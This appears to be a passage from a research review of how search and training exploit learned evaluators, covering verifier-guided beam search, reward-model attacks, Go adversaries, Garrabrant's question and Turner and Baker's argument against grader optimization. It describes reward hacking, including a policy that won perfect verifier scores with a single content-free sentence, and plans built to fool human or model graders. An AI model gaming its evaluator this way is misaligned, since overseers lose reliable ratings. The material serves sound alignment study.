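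The last row shows the method Fadeeva and colleagues propose. It accepts each suggested step with a probability that rises with both kinds of score, so it favours highly rated steps but sometimes keeps lower-rated ones. It builds five solutions independently and takes a vote. The result suggests that the damage comes more from always taking the top-rated candidates than from using the verifier during the search.

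A simple theory predicts how wide a search can usefully be. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider n candidates of which exactly one is correct. Its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and the verifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates then gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from luck alone. This stays below Δ as long as n is at most

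1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

The limit is about 3 candidates when Δ = σ, 8 when Δ = 2σ, and 91 when Δ = 3σ, so small improvements in the verifier allow much wider searches.

The theory assumes there is one correct candidate, however many the search draws. If a fixed share were correct instead, a higher score would always make a candidate more likely to be correct, and drawing more candidates would not hurt. In that case, independent noise couldn't explain the decline, just as it couldn't for reward models. The verifier would have to make errors that the search can find repeatedly.

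Experiments by Dalal and colleagues show how much the scorer matters. They ran beam search with three models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When the search scored each solution by the probability the model assigned to its text, keeping four candidates instead of one left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 points. With a trained verifier as the scorer, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. They didn't test wider beams or compare beam search with best-of-N using the same amount of compute. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger beams also didn't improve beam search on several much larger models, including GPT-OSS-120B.

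Guided search beats independent sampling in some studies. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found that Monte Carlo tree search stayed ahead as the number of generated solutions grew, followed by beam search and then best-of-N. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) reports higher accuracy on MATH than best-of-N or beam search, with 44% fewer verifier calls. Its method first rejects steps that break explicit rules, such as using an undefined symbol, and then checks more candidates where the choice is uncertain. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that beam search has an advantage over best-of-N when estimates of the model's own token probabilities guide the search and a reward model scores only complete responses.

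### Gradients and reinforcement learning against step verifiers

Beam search can only choose among steps that the language model would write anyway. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched more freely. They first used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens to add to wrong solutions of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The search used eight solutions, and the table shows the average score on eight others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

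| Verifier | No added tokens | 100 optimized tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack succeeded only on the smallest verifier. On that verifier, the score stayed high under small changes to the optimized tokens, across a region about twice as large as the one around random tokens.

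On the Qwen verifier, the optimized tokens lowered the score even on the solutions used in the search, from 0.658 to 0.437. The search may simply have been weak, and the next experiment supports that reading. The team used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to maximize the Qwen verifier's scores, without using the verifier's gradients. Within 100 steps the scores reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which had no errors because it included no mathematics.

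The gradient attack had a harder task than reinforcement learning because it had to leave the wrong solution in place, and the team scored each solution by its worst step. Reinforcement learning could drop the solution altogether.

Reinforcement learning against the smaller Skywork verifier raised the average score from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from style by having the solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. These problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of getting high scores by solving them correctly.

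### Adversaries for a Go program

KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. Its neural network rates positions and suggests moves, and a tree search uses those ratings to choose a move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained to beat KataGo. They learned from wins and losses and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they did not use the network's gradients.

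The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while KataGo is behind under the scoring rules used. Training it took about 20 days on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. This attack fails if KataGo is given a special rule for passing. The second adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation won 94% of its games against KataGo with the passing rule added, even when KataGo's tree search visited 4,096 positions per move.

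KataGo's own training is the closest thing to random sampling in these figures. KataGo had played 56.6 million games against itself without learning to avoid the ring-shaped trap. The strongest version of the second adversary played about a million games, less than 2% as many, but its training used 14% as much computation as KataGo's because its opponent searched many positions for each move late in training. Both programs improved through sequential search, so the difference lies mainly in their aims. KataGo was trained to find strong moves against an opponent with the same blind spots, while the adversary was trained only to beat KataGo.

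### Designs optimized against a learned predictor

Engineers and biologists sometimes have a fixed set of designs with measured performance and cannot easily test new ones. They can train a network f to predict performance from a design, then follow its input gradient towards designs with higher predictions. Gradient attacks on image classifiers use the same method, with the same full access to gradients, for a different purpose. The search tends to find designs that perform worse than the network predicts.

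*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) proposes a remedy that resembles adversarial training. During training, it takes designs from the dataset, moves them several steps up the current network's gradient, and penalizes high predictions for the results. In simplified form, the network's weights minimize

prediction error on the dataset + α × average f(x) over the designs found by gradient ascent,

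where α sets the strength of the penalty. In adversarial training for images, the correct label of a perturbed photograph is known. Here nobody has measured the new designs, so the method has to treat a high prediction for them as suspect. It can therefore also lower the predictions for designs that really are better than any in the dataset.

If developers can afford new ratings, they can instead have people rate the inputs the search finds and train a new evaluator on those ratings. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reward models from their curve for reinforcement learning. If the search covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k, assuming the constants stay the same from stage to stage and the distances add up. The new ratings then remove part of the loss described by β, but they leave α unchanged,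 so they don't recover what the search loses to ordinary noise in the scores.

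## What the contrast implies for agents that search over plans

A planning agent considers possible plans, predicts their outcomes, and carries out the one it rates highest. If a learned evaluator supplies the ratings, an adversarial input is a bad plan with a high rating. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want, have asked whether such plans, like adversarial images, are rare among random samples but easy to find by iterated search.

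### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, compared two ways of designing a rocket. In the first, an AI system produces designs that meet written specifications, and a person looks at them one at a time until one seems good enough. In the second, the developers also build an accurate model of that person. The AI system optimizes its designs for both the specifications and the person's predicted approval, and the person then reviews them as before.

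The final check is the same in both procedures, but the second worried Garrabrant more. In the first, nothing has optimized the designs for approval, so the person's verdict is still new evidence about them. In the second, the system may have found designs that win approval without being any good. Garrabrant guessed that human approval is a good guide to value when plans are sampled, even in great numbers, but a bad one when they are found by local search, a sequential search that improves a candidate in small steps.

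To test this, Garrabrant proposed choosing a true value function V and an imperfect proxy U. The experimenter draws some inputs at random, improves others by local search on U, and then compares the average true value of inputs with nearly the same proxy score:

E[V(x) | U(x) ≈ u] after random sampling, against the same average after local search.

Local search usually reaches higher scores than sampling. Comparing plans with equal scores removes this difference, so the comparison can show whether a given score is less trustworthy when local search produced it.

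Best-of-N cannot do worse than plain sampling on this test. If μ(x) is the density from which the candidates come and F(u) is the share of candidates that score below u, the density of the winner is

N × μ(x) × F(U(x))^(N−1).

The factor that multiplies μ(x) depends on x only through its score, so two inputs with equal scores keep the same relative odds for any N, and the average true value at each score stays the same. Local search lacks this property because the inputs it concentrates on depend on the proxy's slopes.

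### The small-network experiment

Two researchers who had discussed the question with Garrabrant at a workshop ran the test on small neural networks. Each network took ten numbers between 0 and 1 and had three hidden layers of ten units. Untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy learned them too easily, so the researchers trained a network on 1,023 random data points and used it as the true value function. For the proxy, they trained a second network of the same design on the first network's values at 50 random points.

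In one experiment, researchers drew a million random inputs and took 50 gradient steps on each to raise its proxy score. They then sorted the original and optimized inputs into narrow bands by proxy score and compared their true values. Averaged over ten repetitions, the optimized inputs had lower true value than random inputs in the same band, fairly consistently across the range of scores.

The effect reversed when they trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes at the sampled points instead of its values. Gradient-optimized inputs then had higher true value than random ones with the same score. As a check, the researchers drew 100 points at a time and kept the best. This gave the same results as plain sampling, as the formula implies.

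A simple model explains both results. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and both vary over the input space like random hilly landscapes. When random sampling finds a high score, the share of the excess that is real is, on average,

(variance of the true value) / (variance of the true value + variance of the error).

For a small gradient step in many dimensions, the same formula gives the real share of the gain, with average squared slopes in place of variances. A small error can still have steep slopes if it varies over short distances. The table shows calculated shares for an error with one ninth of the true value's variance.

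| Width of the error's hills, compared with the true value's | Real share, random sampling | Real share, first gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times narrower | 90% | 8% |
| The same | 90% | 90% |
| Ten times wider | 90% | 99.9% |

A proxy that matches values at scattered points can still have the wrong slopes between them, which would put it nearer the first row. Matching the slopes as well moves it towards the last row. So the answer to Garrabrant's question depends on the shape of the evaluator's errors, and neither kind of search is more trustworthy in general.

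One person who replied to Garrabrant predicted that local search would be safer for designing rockets. They argued that working rockets probably have many near neighbours that almost work, so a search can climb towards them from many starting points, whereas a small change would spoil a design that succeeds by sending the examiner a persuasive message. The argument is plausible for rockets, but it fails for image classifiers, whose errors near a photograph form large connected regions.

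### How far the experiment carries

The experiment shows that gradient search can, but does not always, make a given score less trustworthy. It gives much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for a real evaluator, because a network trained on random data has none of the structure of human preferences. Fifty examples are also very few for ten dimensions, where a grid with two values per dimension has 1,024 points.

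Ten input dimensions are also too few to reproduce the main difference between noise and search on images. A random direction in ten dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.32 with the gradient, far more than it would in the pixel space of a photograph. Random sampling could therefore reach many of the same scores as gradient search, which made the comparison possible. For a large evaluator, there may be no score that both methods reach in practice.

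The closest evidence from larger models is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores, and the two looked similarly harmful. But reinforcement learning doesn't follow the evaluator's input gradient, so it may exploit steep, narrow errors less directly.

### When more sampling does harm

Sampling isn't safe at every scale either. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* examines how hard to optimize a measurement that equals the goal plus an independent error. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimize for it.) More optimization keeps helping if the error is light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, but optimizing too hard does harm if the error is heavy-tailed.

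For example, suppose that the true value of plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator is usually right, but for about one plan in a million it adds an error in the thousands, and these errors vary widely in size. The top-rated of 100 plans has an average true value of about 2.5, because a large error is unlikely among so few. Among ten million plans, about ten have large errors. The top-rated plan is then the one with the largest error, and its true value averages about zero.

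Garrabrant's guess about sampling "even in great numbers" should thus be limited to numbers well below the point at which a seriously overrated plan is likely to turn up. Local search can find such a plan much sooner because it doesn't rely on drawing one by chance.

### The argument against grader optimization

In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued against a whole class of designs. In these designs, an actor proposes plans and a grader, which may be a learned evaluator, rates them. Their example is an agent that people want to produce diamonds. The argument has four premises:

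1. The agent's only aim is to find plans that the grader rates as highly as possible.
2. Any grader that people can build will give some bad plans higher ratings than any good plan.
3. The space of possible plans is enormous, and a capable actor searches it well enough to find such plans.
4. Nothing else in the agent counts against a plan that fools the grader.

A sufficiently capable agent will therefore choose a plan that fools the grader, and may produce no diamonds. It can do this without tampering with any equipment. Even if the grader were a mathematical formula, or the verdict a wise person would give after long thought, the agent would still look for plans that the grader would overrate.

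The argument also doesn't depend on human values being complicated. Turner and Baker think it applies equally to planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, if a superintelligent actor can search over real-world plans. They take this as a sign that the design is at fault, rather than the goal.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. Contrary to a common hope, Turner and Baker argue that checking a plan is no longer easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to defeat it.

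For the third premise, they rely on the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest-rated of many options to be overrated. They say the effect gets stronger as the agent considers more options. With independent options and light-tailed errors, it strengthens slowly. The largest of three normally distributed errors averages 0.85 standard deviations, and the largest of a billion only about 6. The premise is much stronger if the errors are heavy-tailed, or if the actor searches sequentially and can move towards the errors. It is strongest for an ideal agent that compares all possible plans and so finds the grader's worst error, however rare it is.

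### Agents that care about diamonds

Turner and Baker don't conclude that planning agents are hopeless. They distinguish a child who wants to work hard from a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. The two behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he notices and starts to exploit things that affect his mother's judgement but have nothing to do with work. The first child has no reason to look for these things.

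In later essays, Turner applied the distinction to AI. An agent that cares about diamonds may well rate its plans, and may sometimes overrate one by accident. But if it can reason about its own thinking, it can predict that searching for plans that would trick its judgement leads to fewer diamonds, so it avoids that kind of search. Its evaluations therefore need to be accurate only for the plans it normally considers, not for every possible plan.

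Turner sketched such an agent in code. It starts with an empty plan and draws five possible changes from a generative model, which has learned what sensible changes look like. It keeps a change if the predicted number of diamonds goes up, and repeats this until no suggested change helps.

SimBA and Square Attack use the same rule on images. So any safety in the sketch must come from the source of the suggested changes and from the agent's ability to choose how it searches. Turner relies on both and acknowledges that the code leaves a lot out.

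### Replies

Some critics deny that agents can avoid the problem by caring about the right thing. Their example is an agent with a value network, a world model that predicts the effects of actions, and a tree search that picks the action with the best predicted value. This agent has no malicious component, but the search looks for whatever makes the value network's output largest, including the network's errors. One critic said that almost every design for a powerful reinforcement-learning agent has some part that works like this.

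The debate concerned an imaginary substance called "liemonds", easily made fakes that the agent's value network cannot distinguish from diamonds. A defender of Turner's view argued that an agent trained on real diamonds would look up how people make diamonds and would have no reason to investigate fakes, because making liemonds takes different steps that training had never rewarded. The critic replied that a good general planner would discover the easier route anyway. For instance, people who value saving lives have thought of uploading minds into computers, although nothing in human evolution rewarded that idea.

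Experiments on guided search support the critic on one point, that a search can exploit an evaluator simply by keeping what scores well. The beam search that Snell and colleagues tested seemed to exploit errors in its verifier, although nothing in beam search represents a wish to do so. These experiments don't test Turner's proposal, because an agent that understood its own weaknesses might limit such a search, and beam search lacks that understanding.

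Another critic accepted the argument against graders but thought it applied equally to instilling values. Developers may get the love of diamonds slightly wrong when they instil it. If they accidentally reward a plan that produces a picture of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures. The agent then isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but to the developers the result looks the same as a fooled grader. On this view, the errors in a grader should be compared in size with the errors in instilled values, and the argument against graders leaves out the second kind.

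Turner answers that small errors in an agent's values have different effects from small errors in a grader. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But a grader that is slightly wrong on average can be very wrong about one plan, and an actor searching for high scores needs to find only one such plan. This argument is persuasive for differences like colour, but much less so for an agent that values pictures of diamonds.

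The critic also objected to the second premise, arguing that a grader needs to be right only about the plans the actor can find, not every conceivable plan. The grader could see the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan, and it could reject plans that would make the actor much more capable without also improving the grader. Whether such a grader is possible is an open question, and experiments on image classifiers are evidence about this only if searching for plans is sufficiently like searching for images.

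### How plans differ from images

An attacker can set each pixel of an image independently, and almost any combination is a valid picture. A plan has to be feasible for the agent, and its consequences have to follow from its actions, which rules out many inputs that would fool the evaluator. But attacks can succeed under constraints like these. The adversaries that beat KataGo could play only legal moves, and suffix attacks on language models can use only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A planning agent also uses a learned world model to judge what is feasible, so the search may find plans that seem to work only because the world model is wrong.

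Plans often come from a model of ordinary behaviour, such as a language model trained on human text, and this can strongly protect against choosing a plan that fools the evaluator. The search can choose such a plan only if the model writes one. If the model does so with probability p, the highest-rated of N independent plans is a fooling one with probability at most N × p. With p at one in a billion, choosing the highest-rated of 1,000 plans raises the risk to at most one in a million, however much the evaluator overrates fooling plans.

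Choosing step by step weakens this guarantee. Suppose an agent builds a 20-step plan by drawing five candidates for each step and keeping the highest-rated. This can make any particular step up to five times as likely as it would be with a single draw, so it can make a complete plan up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, times as likely. Drawing five complete plans and keeping the highest-rated also requires writing 100 steps, but it makes any particular plan at most five times as likely.

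These factors are upper limits. Step-by-step search comes near its limit only if the evaluator scores the fooling plan above the alternatives from the first step. If the plan's score rises only at the last step, the earlier scores don't guide the search towards it, and most of the advantage disappears.

The protection also weakens if developers train the model on its own best plans. If the model learns to imitate perfectly the best of four of its earlier plans, a particular plan can become up to four times as likely. After ten rounds, it can be up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Reinforcement learning similarly moves the model towards whatever the evaluator rewards, so the original model's tendency to produce good plans no longer limits the risk.

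Some fooling plans may have no path of rising scores leading to them, so the results of earlier queries can't guide a search toward them. But a search doesn't always need scores for unfinished plans. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on reward models, the gibberish scored highly only once it was nearly complete, and reinforcement learning still found it by comparing complete responses.

### Approval without gradients

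An agent usually can't compute the gradient of a person's approval, or of a separate company's evaluator. This is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because attacks on image classifiers succeed with only the classifier's scores, or even with yes-or-no answers. The main obstacle is the number of queries, because no person will examine thousands of nearly identical rocket designs. A search that receives only yes-or-no answers also has no accepted plan to work from if the person rejects every early one.

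If an agent has a copy of the evaluator, the limit on queries no longer applies. In Garrabrant's second procedure, the AI system has an accurate model of the person and can search against it offline, using gradients if the model is a neural network, and the person sees only the result.

A plan that fools the copy may not fool the person. Garrabrant called this the more benign failure, since the person would then reject the plan. Small perturbations of images rarely transfer between networks. If plans behave similarly, searching with a crude copy would mostly produce plans that the person would recognize as bad. A more accurate copy would share more of the person's errors, so a plan that exploited them would be more likely to pass the person's final check. Improving the copy could therefore make the procedure more dangerous, unless the search also gets better at finding plans that are actually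 good.

### Whether training corrects the exploits it finds

People can relabel an overrated plan and retrain the evaluator, whereas deployed image classifiers usually aren't retrained after each attack. In the debate about liemonds, the critic doubted that this would solve the problem. Suppose that an agent stumbles on an error in its value network about every 100 training steps, and that people notice and correct it within 50. The correction changes the value network but doesn't penalize the part of the agent that tried an odd trick, which was rewarded before the correction arrived. After enough rounds, the agent might have a good value network for its training environment and a lasting habit of looking for tricks. In a new environment, the value network would then have new errors for the agent to find.

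The defender thought the habit would fade because tricks earn nothing on balance once people have corrected them, while ordinary ways of making diamonds keep earning rewards and gain more influence over the agent's decisions. The defender also expected a competitive agent to keep updating its values after deployment. The critic suggested sending the penalty to the action-choosing network as well, but worried that this would discourage exploration and might generalize no better than the value network.

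Neither side had experiments on agents that search over plans, but experiments on repeatedly corrected classifiers support a middle position. Corrections seem to make exploits harder to find without removing them, and how much harder varies greatly between tasks. Adversarial training made the text classifiers of Howe and colleagues much harder to attack, whereas the image network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained on universal perturbations was still easy to fool with a new perturbation.

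### Helper models

Developers already use some models to train or check others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls the models that do this "helpers" and argues that their weaknesses matter more than those of the main system. A helper that the main system can fool may train it to pursue the wrong thing, whereas a main system that outsiders can fool is not necessarily dangerous.

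The essay rates several approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. These ratings are subjective.

| Use of the helper | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
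| Repeated imitation of a model that can consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two approaches are the riskiest because training directly rewards the main system for a high rating. The training process itself can be the adversary, even if the main system has no plans of its own. Imitation creates little pressure of this kind, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that it reaches only about human performance. An auditing tool is safer if developers use it only for a final check. If they change the training settings and try again each time a model fails, they bring back some pressure to fool the tool.

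The essay defines robustness as solved when nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gives a 20% chance that robustness is solved before transformative AI, 45% that it is solved afterwards, and 35% that it never is. These are guesses from 2023, based largely on how little a decade of work on image classifiers had achieved and on the defeat of superhuman Go programs.

One critic replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't need a reward model that withstands every attack. If people keep rating new answers, the reward model only has to be right about the answers the current main system is likely to give. When training finds an exploit, people see and correct it, so a lack of robustness mainly means developers need more ratings. The critic thought that larger models learn from fewer ratings, which would make the problem easier over time.

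A defender of the essay's position accepted much of this but thought that the number of ratings needed could become enormous. A modest number would be enough if one correction taught the reward model to recognize a whole family of exploits, but if people had to correct most exploits one at a time, they might as well rate the main system's answers directly. The defender expected the problem to get worse when developers use long reinforcement learning to push a model beyond human performance, because people couldn't supply enough new ratings.

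Both sides agreed that this process offers no protection when the human raters are fooled too. In that case, the new ratings train the reward model to repeat the raters' mistake.

The defender also proposed a way to avoid rewarding exploits at all. Developers would train the main system for a while, collect human ratings of the result, and update the reward model. They would then return the main system to its earlier state and retrain it with the updated reward model, moving on only when people approved of the outcome. This would take more computation and more ratings, but the final system would never have been rewarded for the exploits that people caught.

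Other measures limit the search instead of strengthening the evaluator. Developers can keep the main system from querying tools that it doesn't need for training. They can stop reinforcement learning early, or use best-of-N with a modest N. They can also use several helpers and investigate when any one of them flags a problem. The helpers have to differ in more than their training runs, since exploits can transfer between similar models.
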